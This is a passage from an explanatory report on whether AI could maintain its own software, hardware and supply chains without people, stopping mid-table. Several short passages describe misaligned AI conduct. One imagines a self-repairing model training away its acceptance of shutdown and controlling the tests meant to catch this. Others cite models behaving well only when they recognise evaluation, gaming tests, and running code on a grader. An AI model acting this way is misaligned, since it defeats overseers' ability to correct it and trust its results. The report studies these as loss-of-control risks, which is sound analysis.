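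OpenAI stopped using the SWE-bench Verified benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had often failed. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the problem description had serious flaws. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

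The other flaw pushed scores up. The bug reports and their fixes are public, so models had seen some of them in training. When OpenAI prompted models from three companies, all of them could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some bug reports.

OpenAI recommended another version, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation too in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a separate audit, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%.

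The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have written incomplete fixes that passed weak tests, guessed what a strict test required, or already been exposed to the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

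Models have almost certainly become much better at fixing code, since no flaw found in these audits would by itself explain a rise of 57 points. But the scores don't show how often a current model correctly repairs a bug it hasn't seen before. Some errors raise the scores and others lower them, and these errors are larger than the differences between leading models. Even a sound version of the benchmark would be weak evidence of whether a model can maintain a live system, because the model gets a written description of the fault and never has to deploy its patch.

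### Repairing the model itself

A fault can also be in the model's weights. If a failing disk damages the file that stores them, the repair is simple. The system compares the file's checksum, a short number computed from its contents, with the correct value, and loads a clean copy if the two differ.

A fault that the model learnt in training is harder to repair. Suppose a model has picked up a habit of telling users that their work is finished when it isn't. Every clean copy has the same habit, and developers normally can't find a faulty line to fix because the habit is spread across a very large number of weights. They usually train the model further on examples of the behaviour they want, test it on a sample of situations, and go back to the old weights if the model gets worse. Further training can also change other behaviour, so they have to test much more than the original habit.

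An AI can do much of this work, including writing the examples, running the training and grading the answers. The test is again the weak point. Fu and colleagues cite a study of whether models can tell when someone is evaluating them, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that recognises a test might behave well during it but keep its old habit otherwise, so a failed repair would appear to have worked.

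Repairing software also requires deciding what counts as a fault. If developers trained a model to accept being switched off, and the model later ran its own repairs, it could treat that acceptance as a defect and train it away. It might also be in charge of the tests that should have caught the change. For loss of control, this matters more than whether the AI is a good programmer, because even an AI with modest repair skills could undo a correction people had made.

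### Long periods without supervision

An AI that maintained its own software would have to keep doing so for years. The study of AI services described earlier counted 156 incidents in three months. If an agent repaired 64% of them, its success rate on Incident-Arena, about 56 would remain. The actual number would be lower, because some incidents are easier than Incident-Arena's tasks and an agent could try again after a failed repair. But if a repair disabled the agent itself, it could not try again.

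Let f be the chance that a repair does this. The chance of getting through n repairs is then

(1 − f)^n

At 156 incidents every three months, an agent would make 624 repairs a year. If one repair in 1,000 were fatal, the agent would have about a 54% chance of lasting the year, and if one in 10,000 were fatal, about a 94% chance. An agent could improve these odds by running a second copy on separate machines, ready to restore the first. Human operators do something similar when they keep backups and install an update on a few servers before the rest.

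A second copy of an AI doesn't help with a fault that both copies share, such as a bad update to the inference engine that runs them. The two copies are also likely to misunderstand a program in the same way. The AI that treated 0°C as a sensible answer when no sensors responded would probably also write a test that expected 0°C.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro suggests how much an AI reviewer can miss. Human engineers flagged weak tests in 9.4% of the tasks, while AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, flagged them in 4.1%. Using a different company's model as the reviewer might help, but Fu and colleagues found that AI judges sometimes agreed poorly about whether an agent had cheated.

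Agents may also learn to satisfy the monitoring instead of fixing the service. Fu and colleagues found that all the models they examined tried to game the tests. In an earlier version of one task, an agent found a flaw that let it run its own code on the machine that graded it. A human operator who discovered this could fix the flaw and stop trusting the agent's results. An AI running alone would have to notice the problem itself while its dashboard showed a working service.

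Some faults also require physical access to the machine. An agent can stop sending work to a server with a broken chip and move the job elsewhere, often within seconds, but it can't replace the chip. If a bad network setting cuts off the agent's only connection to a machine, someone has to walk over and plug in a cable.

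## Can machines repair the hardware in a data centre?

Data-centre hardware breaks every day. Software can usually keep the service going, but replacing the broken parts is still mostly a job for technicians. Several companies are testing robots that might take over some of this work.

### How often hardware fails

Some of the best public figures on hardware failures come from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which covers 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Training is a hard test of hardware because the chips work in step, so one failure can stop them all. The job stopped 466 times, and 419 of those stops were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Yet its engineers had to do significant manual work only three times, and automation handled the rest.

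The three interventions in eight weeks were to get the training job running again, so the cluster may have needed more than three repairs. If software dropped a server with a dead GPU from the job, somebody still had to replace the GPU later, and the figure probably doesn't include that visit.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server holds eight GPUs, a common arrangement, the Llama 3 rate was just under 4, so reliability had improved. Hardware still caused 78% of the interruptions. The most common fault, at 23%, was in the memory attached to the GPUs, while cooling accounted for only 2 of 678 interruptions.

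Some of these faults didn't require a new part. Rebooting the server usually fixed an operating system crash, and many of the storage-drive failures came from a bug in the drives' built-in software.

Larger clusters have more parts that can fail. Salpekar and colleagues estimated that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole job took up to 10 minutes, so the cluster would have spent only 44% of its time on useful training.

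The hardest faults to deal with were the ones that didn't stop anything. A faulty chip can get a sum wrong without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. This and related numerical faults caused 37 interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job, and Meta's engineers traced them all to seven servers. Each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring numbers in a model of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The engineers worked out which server had been handling that part of the model, then tested it. They have since built a tool that runs the same calculations on servers to find any whose results differ.

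### Working around a broken part

When a GPU fails during training, software typically goes through these steps:

1. **Find the faulty server.** Every GPU may have stopped, but most are only waiting for another one. Meta's software collects data from all of them every 5 to 20 seconds and works out which GPU the rest are waiting for. When engineers caused about 1,500 failures on purpose, it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases.
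2. **Remove it from the job.** The server stays in its rack but gets no more work.
3. **Bring in a standby.** Operators keep some working GPUs idle for this purpose.
4. **Go back to the last checkpoint.** A checkpoint is a saved copy of the half-trained model. All the GPUs load it and carry on from there.

Salpekar and colleagues avoided stopping the whole cluster by dividing it into groups of several thousand GPUs, each training a copy of the model on its own share of the data. If a GPU fails, only its group stops. When the repaired group rejoins, it copies the latest state from the others. This cut the delay after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%.

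The "repaired" group contains a spare server in place of the broken one, so the cluster has one fewer spare. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes an openly documented language model trained on 60 servers, with four more in reserve. Hardware problems occurred almost every week. If each problem had disabled a server and nobody had repaired any, the reserve would have lasted about a month.

More generally, if N machines are in use, each with a failure rate of λ a year, and there are S spares, the spares last for about

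S / (λN) years

In the earlier example of 100,000 chips failing at 5% a year, a couple of hundred spares would usually be enough to take over from failed chips while technicians made repairs. Without technicians, the spares would run out in about two weeks, and the software that moves work off failed chips would have no spares left to move it to.

Running out of spares wouldn't stop the cluster immediately. Training could continue on fewer groups, and keeping a trained model running is easier still, because each copy needs only a small part of the cluster. As more chips failed, the system would become slower or serve fewer requests.

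### Servers sealed under the sea

Microsoft has tested running servers where nobody could repair them. In 2018, engineers on its Project Natick lowered 864 servers to the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland, in a sealed steel cylinder filled with dry nitrogen. When they brought the cylinder up two years later, Microsoft reported that the servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparable group on land.

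The engineers suspected that fewer servers failed because nitrogen is less corrosive than ordinary air and because nobody was there to jostle the equipment. The second explanation fits Uptime's finding that human error contributes to most outages. If servers on land failed at 5% a year, one-eighth of that rate would be about 0.6%. After five years, 97% of the servers with the lower rate would still work, compared with 78% of those on land.

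Natick is good evidence that a sealed data centre can need far fewer repairs than an ordinary one, but weaker evidence that an AI could do without maintenance. The cylinder's electricity came from the shore, where people maintained the supply, and the two-year trial was too short to show how the equipment would age. Racks of today's AI chips also produce much more heat than Natick's servers did. Microsoft confirmed in 2024 that it was no longer building underwater data centres, though it said it would apply the lessons elsewhere.

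### What robots do in data centres now

Robots have patrolled and inspected data centres for several years. *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems?* (Xie and Li, 2023) describes one that toured a working data centre and checked its equipment. Staff could watch through a virtual-reality headset and take control of the robot. People still had to deal with its errors, recheck some equipment and replace anything broken. Alibaba was developing a robot to replace faulty disks at the time.

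Robot dogs do similar inspection work. Jacobs's *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities* reports that Novva, a data-centre company in Utah, uses them to look for overheating power units and failing cooling systems. The dogs alert on-site technicians when they find a problem.

Meta has gone further. WIRED revealed in September 2026, from interviews with current and former employees, that the company was testing robots for hands-on repairs. Summaries of that report by tbreak, TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* and Bai (2026), in *Meta prova i robot nei data center*, describe these jobs:

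| Job | Machine | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Moving heavy server racks | Self-driving tugger | In use at several sites |
| Tracking inventory | Wheeled robot with a barcode reader | In use, and on trial for spotting failures |
| Pressing a power button when an operator asks | Finger-like device | In use at some sites |
| Network cabling | Two-armed Watney robots | On trial in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025 |
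| Switching servers off and on | Kinova robot arm | Under evaluation |
| Reseating components | ABB robots | On trial in New Albany, Ohio |

Reseating a component means pulling it out and pushing it back in, which can fix a bad connection. Reseating and switching a server off and on are both quick repairs that need no new parts. Robots that did both reliably would save technicians a lot of walking, but a burnt-out GPU would still need replacing.

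The robots being tested also need supervision and can be slower than technicians, according to Techstrong IT. The inventory robot's camera can't tell red indicator lights from green ones, so people have to do some of the checks. Clubic's *Meta n'a pas seulement voulu remplacer les humains par l'IA* adds that the robots still can't handle the complicated cabling of Nvidia's newest processors. Bai notes that in earlier industry trials, robots sometimes crushed servers while attempting simple tasks.

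One Meta technician thought the robots could eventually take over up to 80% of some people's workload. This is a guess, but it isn't absurd, since much of a technician's day is spent on short, repetitive jobs. The remaining 20% would probably include the faults that are hardest to fix without a person. The reported trials also involve servers and cables, while many serious outages begin in the power and cooling equipment. Meta itself is paying to train thousands of people a year as electricians, mechanics and plumbers.

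Cables are a particular problem because they bend, tangle and block access to other parts. Microsoft has tested a pair of robot arms that work together. One moves the cables aside, and the other plugs a transceiver (the part that connects a fibre-optic cable to a machine) into the port behind them. The arms completed the whole job both in simulation and in real-world tests. An earlier Microsoft project avoided the problem by designing the building for robots. It stores data on pieces of glass, and robots carry the glass between the machines that write, store and read it.

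Robots may take over more of the repair work as operators redesign data centres for them, even if the robots' hands improve slowly. Today's server racks are designed for people who can reach behind them and sort out the wiring. Replacing a server would take much less dexterity if it slid into place like a drawer and connected automatically to power, cooling and the network.

### A data centre designed for robots

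The most detailed plan for a data centre repaired by machines puts it in orbit, where sending a technician is extremely expensive. In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026), of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, works out what it would take to maintain a solar-powered data centre with 1 megawatt (MW) of computing. His design has ten active spacecraft of 100 kilowatts each and one in reserve. The active spacecraft hold a total of 200 computing cartridges, each weighing about 25 kg. Robots can replace a cartridge without touching a loose cable.

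The estimate of repairs comes from multiplying the number of each type of part by its failure rate. For example, 200 cartridges with a failure rate of 12% a year give 24 replacements. The total for all parts is about 70 replacements a year for failure or wear. The robots would also do 323 to 349 planned replacements, mostly to install newer chips and storage.

| Work in a year | 1 MW | 1 GW (1,000 times as much) |
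|---|---|---|
| Replacements after failure or wear | About 70 | About 70,000 |
| Planned upgrades and renewals | 323–349 | 323,000–349,000 |
| All operations | 393–419 | 393,000–419,000 |
| Robot-hours | 560–700 | 560,000–700,000 |

The 1 GW column comes from simple multiplication. A robot in this design works about 3,500 hours a year, and the 1 MW data centre needs less than a quarter of that. Turyshev still wants three or four robots there, so that repairs can continue if one breaks down. He calculates that a 1 GW data centre would need roughly 230 to 330 robots, not counting reserves and specialised machines.

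The robots would also have to be very reliable. If a robot fails at a job, it tries again, changes its tool or hands the job to another robot. If none of this works, the job needs outside help and counts as an exception. Turyshev's target is no more than one exception per 1,000 operations. A 1 GW data centre, with about 400,000 operations a year, would then have at most about 400 exceptions a year. If the rate were one in 100, it would have about 4,000, or 11 a day.

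An exception may not be a permanent failure, because a visiting repair spacecraft or an astronaut could deal with it. Even some routine jobs would involve people, since operators on the ground would control the robots that replace pumps and batteries. For a 1 GW data centre in orbit, Turyshev's model implies enough unusual repairs and planned campaign work to occupy about 20 to 25 technicians there.

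If no people were available, the exceptions might do less damage than one would expect from their number. A 1 GW data centre would have 200,000 cartridges. If each of the 400 exceptions disabled one cartridge, the data centre would lose 0.2% of its computing power a year, far less than it would lose to ordinary failures if nobody replaced the parts. The danger would come from the few exceptions that blocked other repairs, such as a robot jammed on the rail that the other robots use, or a leak that shut down a whole spacecraft's cooling.

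All these figures are design assumptions, and nobody has built anything like this. Turyshev thinks the true exception rate could differ from early estimates by a factor of 10 to 100. Robots have replaced batteries and cameras on the International Space Station, but people on the ground controlled the robots, which did far fewer jobs than a data centre would need. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one repair in 1,000 fails permanently, engineers would need about 3,000 realistic trials in a row without such a failure.

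### Survival takes fewer repairs than good service

Turyshev's data centre has customers, so he wants it to deliver at least 99.95% of its computing power over the year, with hardware that keeps up with its competitors'. An AI that only needed to survive could accept much worse performance.

Such an AI could first skip the upgrades. About 260 of the planned operations at 1 MW replace computing, storage and network parts, largely because better ones have come out. If it skipped these, the robots would still have 63 to 84 planned renewals of equipment such as pumps, batteries and power converters, plus the 70 replacements for failure or wear, or about 133 to 154 operations a year. That is roughly a third of the commercial figure.

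The AI could also leave dead computing cartridges in place. At a failure rate of 12% a year, about 55% would still work after five years, though cartridges would probably fail faster as they aged. Many storage and network parts can also fail before the whole system stops. Only about 12 of the 70 yearly failures involve power, cooling, solar panels, communications, flight control or the robots themselves. An AI that accepted a gradual loss of capacity might therefore need only one urgent repair a month, plus the renewal of ageing equipment.

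These savings are specific to Turyshev's design, but similar savings should be possible on Earth. Commercial data centres make more repairs than an AI would need just to survive, because their operators try to keep nearly every chip busy. A robot too slow for Meta could still be fast enough for an AI that had lost half its servers and had no users waiting for answers.

A data centre that skips upgrades still needs parts. In the commercial version, rockets deliver 5.3 to 9 tonnes of parts and supplies per megawatt each year, which would be about 15 to 25 tonnes a day at 1 GW. The robots can install cartridges, but factories on Earth have to make them.

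The data centre keeps 21 spare cartridges in orbit. On average, 12 fail in six months, and Turyshev adds nine more in case failures run above average. If deliveries stopped, the 21 spares would last about ten and a half months at the average rate. The robots could then salvage motors, sensors and controllers from broken units. He recommends salvage even for fairly small data centres because it takes little equipment. Recycling scrap into new material is much harder, and he expects it to make sense only with hundreds of tonnes of scrap a year and factories already in orbit.

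### Who repairs the repair robots?

Repair robots break down too. Turyshev allows for 12 major robot units or sets of joints per megawatt and assumes that 10% fail each year, so the robots serving each megawatt would need a major repair about once every ten months. Each repair takes 8 to 20 hours, compared with an hour or an hour and a half for a computing cartridge.

In his design, the robots can replace each other's joints, cameras and controllers. Fixed arms have overlapping reach, so one can work on another, and mobile robots can bring them parts. If a mobile robot loses power, the others can tow it to a fixed arm for repair. A complete spare robot is in storage, and a visiting spacecraft can replace all the local robots if necessary.

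Having several robots helps a great deal as long as repairs continue. Suppose there are four, each working 95% of the time, and any two can handle the critical jobs. If they fail independently, at least two will be working 99.95% of the time. But a bad software update could stop all four at once, and Turyshev warns that shared tools, rails and power supplies could do the same.

The 95% also depends on spare parts. If each robot had a failure rate of 10% a year and nobody could replace what broke, the chance that at least two of the four would still work after ten years would be about 47%. Robots that can repair each other can make good use of a stock of parts, but the number of working robots will still fall once the parts run out.

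Researchers have only begun to build robots that replace their own broken parts. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in its title for a robot's ability to grow or repair itself with parts from its surroundings or from other robots, and to shed parts that no longer work. The robot may use energy and more of the same kinds of part, but no outside machinery.

Their robots are made of bars called Truss Links. Each bar is 28 cm long, can stretch to 43 cm, and has a magnet at each end that attaches to other bars. Six bars can form a tetrahedron (a pyramid with a triangular base), which moves by toppling over or crawling. It can also pick up a seventh bar and use it as a walking stick, which made it more than 66% faster down a slope.

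The robot used one of its bars as a walking stick. In the repair experiment, the researchers treated this bar as if its battery had run out. The robot crawled to a loose bar and latched on to it. The old bar then pulled in its magnets, dropped off and rolled down the slope. The robot toppled over twice to get into position, picked up the new bar and walked away with it. The sequence took a little over six minutes.

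In another experiment, one robot helped build a second by reaching through a gap and lifting a flat arrangement of bars until they could join into a tetrahedron. The team made 61 attempts while working out the set-up. After their final change, the robots succeeded in three out of ten attempts.

People did much more of the work than the word "metabolism" suggests. An operator controlled every physical experiment from a keyboard, sometimes by starting a pre-programmed movement. Wyder and colleagues also supplied finished bars with charged batteries and built a track with slopes and a ledge where the robots needed them. The bars contain motors and electronics that the robots can't make.

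The robots also replaced only whole bars. None of them opened a bar to change a worn motor, which would be closer to what a technician does. To detach, a dead bar had to pull in its magnets with its own motors, so a bar with a jammed motor couldn't have detached itself that way.

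## Could machines make their own chips, power and spare parts?

The Truss Link robots could swap a dead bar for a fresh one, but people had made both bars. An AI that had to last without people would need machines that make parts, and machines that make those machines. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the 1940s how a machine could build a copy of itself. In 1980 a NASA team planned a factory on the Moon that would copy itself, but neither machine would have had to make modern AI chips.

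### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

People had long doubted that a machine could build anything as complicated as itself. They argued that an assembly line can make a car, but no number of cars could make an assembly line. Self-copying also seemed to lead to an infinite regress. To build a copy, a machine needs a description of itself. If that description is one of the machine's parts, it has to include a description of the description, and so on forever.

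Von Neumann's machine has a constructor, which can build any machine from a description of it, and a copier, which duplicates descriptions. A controller tells the other two when to act. The machine also carries a description of these three units, and reproduces like this:

1. The controller starts the copier, which makes a second copy of the description.
2. The controller starts the constructor, which follows the description and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
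3. The controller attaches the spare description to the new machine, which can now do the same.

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, write this in symbols. If A is the constructor, B the copier, C the controller and f(X) a description of X, the process begins with

(A + B + C) + f(A + B + C)

and ends with two of them. The infinite regress disappears because the machine uses the description in two ways, as *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, explains. The constructor treats it as instructions. The copier duplicates it without interpreting it, as a photocopier would, so the description never has to describe itself. (The copier doesn't check it either. If the description contains a mistake and the new machine still works, all its descendants inherit the mistake.)

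For an AI, the copier and the description are the easy parts. Any computer can copy a file, and NASA's team estimated that the data describing its lunar factory, including maps, would take up 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

The constructor is much harder, and von Neumann made its job easier than it would be in reality by imagining it in a "sea" of ready-made parts. It would pick up one part at a time, throwing back the wrong ones until it found the one it needed. He knew that the choice of parts mattered, because with complicated enough parts the problem becomes trivial. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the published report of the NASA study, gives the example of a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise finished.

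### NASA's factory on the Moon

NASA took up the idea because its administrator, Robert Frosch, liked it. In a 1979 speech, he said that the technology for self-replicating machines already existed and that engineers could develop them in "a decade or so". The leaders of the following summer's study still planned to avoid the subject because it was controversial. According to Freitas and Merkle, Frosch came in the third week and insisted that somebody look at it, and four participants formed a separate team to do so.

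The team's factory would start as a 100-tonne "seed" that lands on the Moon and unpacks itself. Robots dig up lunar soil and carry it to a chemical plant, which extracts metals and other elements. A fabrication section casts these into parts and trims them with lasers. Assembly robots put the parts together, and a roof of solar cells powers everything.

| Part of the seed factory | Estimated mass in tonnes |
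|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Roof of solar cells | 22 |
| Fabrication | 0.1–20.4 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Everything else | 3.1–4.2 |
| Total | 63–146 |

The 100-tonne figure is less reliable than it looks. The team chose it partly because four Apollo missions could have landed about that much, and partly because Frosch and others had already used it in public. The team also assumed that the factory would take a year to make its own weight in parts, then checked that its estimates for each section were consistent with this. Freitas and Gilbreath call the numbers crude and the design a proof of principle.

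Growth would be very fast if the assumptions held. After a year of setting up, the number of factories would double every year, so the time T needed to reach N factories is

T = 1 + log₂N

That gives 512 factories after ten years. If every factory helped to build each new one instead of working on its own copy, there would be about 12,400 by then, producing 1.2 million tonnes a year. By year 18 the output would reach 3.7 billion tonnes a year, close to the team's figure for all the world's industry. However, these are working years, and the team allows two calendar years for each in its table, so the first ten would take twenty calendar years.

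NASA never built any of it. The team had proposed starting with a robot that assembles another robot from large ready-made parts such as circuit boards and arm joints. Later versions would use smaller and smaller parts, and eventually build the machines that make them. Frosch left when the government changed in 1981, and his successors didn't fund the work. Nobody has seriously tried to build a self-replicating factory and failed, so the lack of one today is only weak evidence that it's impossible.

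### Closure

The team spent much of its effort on closure, the share of its parts, materials and energy that a production system can make for itself. Freitas and Gilbreath split closure into matter, energy and information. A factory with full closure of matter could still depend on people on Earth for instructions. The factory must also make enough of each part, fast enough. A later engineering paper, *Are self replicating machines feasible*, treats closure of nearly 100% as the most critical requirement, and counts the tools that make the parts as well as the parts.

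Closing a gap tends to open new ones. If the factory can't make ball bearings, its designers add a bearing-grinding machine, but that machine has a motor and a grinding wheel, and the factory has to make those too. Let m be the average number of new kinds of part that each kind of part adds to the list. If m is less than 1, a list that starts with n kinds of part eventually settles at

n / (1 − m)

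A list that starts with 1,000 kinds of part grows to 2,000 if m is 0.5 and to 10,000 if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the list never stops growing.

The world economy already makes all its own machines, so the list is finite. But that economy is enormous, and people work in every part of it. Freitas and Zachary (1981) say that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy is unknown. It would be one of the most useful numbers in the debate about AI, because we would then know how much of industry would have to be run by robots.

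Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated closure at 90–96%. Those studies looked at factories that made particular products, and that range would probably be harder to reach for a factory that has to copy itself. Even at 96%, a 100-tonne factory would make 96 tonnes of each copy and import the other 4. The NASA team called such imports "vitamin parts", because the factory needs only a little of them but can't do without them. Its examples were microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

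Measuring closure by mass makes a factory look more independent than it is, because the hardest parts to make are often the lightest. In NASA's design, the central computer weighs 2.2 tonnes. A factory that could make everything except that computer would have 97.8% closure by mass but couldn't produce a working copy of itself.

A stockpile of vitamin parts would help for a while. With 400 tonnes, the factory could make 100 copies of itself, but if the number of factories kept doubling, the parts would run out during the seventh doubling. The stockpile would last much longer if the AI maintained a single factory without expanding. Replacing that factory completely every 20 years would use only 200 kg of vitamin parts a year. Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency is so demanding because it includes growth.

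The last few per cent of raw materials are also the hardest to supply. A factory on the Moon could get over 90% of its material by processing between 2 and 14 kg of soil for each kilogram of factory. Getting all of it would take more soil, and how much more depends on the design. The team's own factory used 18 elements and needed 45 kg of soil per kilogram. One built from the 84 elements that American industry consumed would need 2,984 kg, because some of them are so rare in lunar soil. Ores on Earth are much richer, but the mines are scattered over several continents.

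### From quartz to a working server

Making an AI chip starts with quartz, and the finished wafer passes through highly specialised machines. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* uses a supply-chain database to show how few companies make these machines. Its market shares date from about 2021, so some will have changed.

| Step | What happens | Where supply is concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | Furnaces and chemical plants turn quartz into very pure silicon | High-purity quartz |
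| Wafers | Machines grow a silicon crystal and slice it into discs | Crystal-growing furnaces, though these are fairly simple |
| Deposition | Machines lay down thin films of material | Two American firms make 91% of one important type of machine |
| Lithography | Light prints the circuit pattern through a mask | One Dutch firm makes all the most advanced scanners, and Japanese firms make 96% of the machines that coat wafers for them |
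| Etching | Machines carve the pattern into the wafer | American and Japanese firms |
| Packaging | Machines cut up the wafer and connect each chip to the outside | Singapore has 98% of the market for integrated assembly tools |
| Server | Workers mount the chips on boards with memory, cooling and power supplies | Transformers and other power equipment are scarce |

A plant builds up a chip in layers, putting the wafer through deposition, lithography and etching many times. The Dutch firm ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography scanners, each about the size of a bus. They contain lasers, mirrors and thousands of other components, so a chip industry that had to make its own scanners would have to make those too. *When the Chips Are Down*, a supply chain analysis by the consultancy BRG, lists precision optics, maintenance networks and tacit knowledge as chokepoints.

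In one respect, the concentration would make the industry easier for an AI to take over. If only one company makes a machine, the AI would have only that company's methods to learn. But it would have no second supplier if that company's factory stopped.

Transformers and cables are heavy and take a lot of steel and copper to make, but they need far less precision than chips, so a robot workforce might learn to make them before it could make chips. It would still have to do a huge amount of ordinary industrial work, including mining, smelting and moving loads of many tonnes. In the Asterisk debate between Cotra and Lee, the interviewer, Clara Collier, asked how anyone could separate the industries that support AI from the rest of the economy, and pointed out that companies may have little incentive to automate some of the small suppliers upstream.

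Chipmakers depend on inputs from other industries, such as helium, which is a by-product of natural gas. In March 2026 Iranian attacks shut down gas production at Ras Laffan in Qatar, which supplied about 30% of the world's helium. Chan (2026), in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*, reported that shortages would start to cause problems within weeks.

Chipmakers mostly avoided the crisis that people expected, even though helium prices on the open market more than doubled, according to Morningstar's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*. They had long-term contracts. EMSNow's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock* reports that the South Korean company SK hynix had also found other suppliers and built up a stock. A shortage of helium and neon in 2022 had already pushed South Korea to diversify.

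So a supply chain can lose nearly a third of an essential input and keep running. The example is less encouraging for machines on their own, because people had negotiated the contracts and filled the warehouses, and people elsewhere were still producing the other 70%.

### How automated are chip plants, power stations and mines?

Some of this work already needs few people. In leading chip plants, vehicles on overhead tracks carry sealed boxes of wafers from machine to machine. Some large mines use driverless lorries, and a solar farm can run for long periods with nobody on site. These examples don't show how many workers the whole supply chain still needs, or which jobs production could not continue without.

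Cotra wants someone to investigate this by mapping what people and robots each do at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and at each stage of power production. She guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. Lee didn't dispute this, but neither had data.

Lee expects that chip plants have already automated most of their routine work. He thinks they still need people mainly because machines sometimes break, and someone with very specific knowledge has to be there on the night shift to fix them. He said he didn't know enough about the industry to have a strong view. If he is right, the remaining jobs are mostly maintenance, which an AI would have to take over to run the plants without people.

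His examples from mining and telecoms are more ordinary, such as climbing a pole to replace a fibre-optic cable or crawling under a floor to connect one. A robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone has to be at that mine to do the remaining 1%.

Factories have looked nearly automatic for decades. Freitas and Zachary describe a system of computer-controlled machine tools at the American manufacturer Ingersoll-Rand that could make about 500 different parts. Three operators and a supervisor ran it on each shift, while older methods would have needed about 30 operators for the same output. Freitas and Zachary also describe a plant that the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc was about to open in 1980, where robots would make other robots. Although people called it the first "unmanned" factory in the machinery industry, it was to have 100 supervisory staff.

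A plant's headcount is a poor guide to how close it is to running itself. Cutting 30 operators to four workers is a major success for a company, but an AI still couldn't run the plant without people if those four did something the machines couldn't. Headcount also leaves out people who work for other companies, such as the engineers that toolmakers send to repair their machines.

### Would the machines and textbooks be enough?

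Lee illustrates Heninger's point about tacit knowledge with a thought experiment in which everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, but the machines and the textbooks remain. Lee thinks the rest of humanity could quite possibly take decades to restart the chip plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know a detail such as the settings that one machine needs to avoid one problem.

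A textbook may not help with some faults. Suppose an etching machine spoils the chips around the edge of each wafer whenever the weather is humid. An engineer who has seen this before lowers the flow of one gas by 2%, and the fault goes away. The fault isn't in the manual because it happens only with that machine in that building. The new setting is probably stored in the machine's software, so an AI could copy it, but the reason for the change might exist only in the engineer's memory. In that case, the AI wouldn't know what to do when the weather changed.

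Cotra and Lee discuss two ways AI systems could acquire this tacit knowledge. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on it, because automating the jobs that depend on it would make money. She also expects AI to get better at learning new things quickly. Given an unfamiliar task, it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee doubts that the profits are so obvious. Replacing the workers would save their salaries, but a plant might not run much faster without them. Cotra replies that the profit would come from building more plants. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, and Collier points out that attempts to expand chipmaking in America have run into a shortage of suitably trained people. Lee accepts that more plants would be profitable, but suspects that America is short of the Taiwanese engineers' expertise, which robots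 that take over routine physical work wouldn't supply.

Lee and Cotra are partly talking about different moments. In Lee's thought experiment, the experts have already gone, and newcomers must work everything out from what is left. Cotra's AI learns the work while the experts are still there to demonstrate it and correct its mistakes. Her version is much easier for the AI, but it relies on companies choosing to train AI in thousands of obscure jobs, some of them at small firms that may never do so.

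Trial and error would also be slow in a chip plant, however clever the AI was. Suppose a wafer takes three months to get through the plant and the process has 20 hidden faults, each of which shows up only after the AI has fixed the one before. Finding them all would take five years if the AI had to wait for finished chips each time, or 20 weeks if it could spot each fault by inspecting unfinished wafers after a week. Running more wafers at once would let it test more settings, but wouldn't get any single wafer through the plant faster.

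An AI would have an advantage over Lee's human newcomers, because once one copy had learnt to run a machine, all the others could use what it had learnt. People have to train each new worker. Lee's guess of decades may therefore be too long for an AI, but there is no direct evidence, because nobody has ever restarted a leading chip plant without its staff.

### The last few tasks

The jobs that are left over matter so much because self-sufficiency needs all of them. Suppose it takes 1,000 tasks, from clearing a blocked conveyor in a mine to aligning a mirror in a scanner. Engineers have a 99.9% chance of automating each one, and success with one tells us nothing about the others. The chance that they automate every task is

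0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

or 37%. On average only one task is left over, which sounds like success, but in most cases at least one is missing and the chain doesn't close.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance that machines can do everything |
|---|---|
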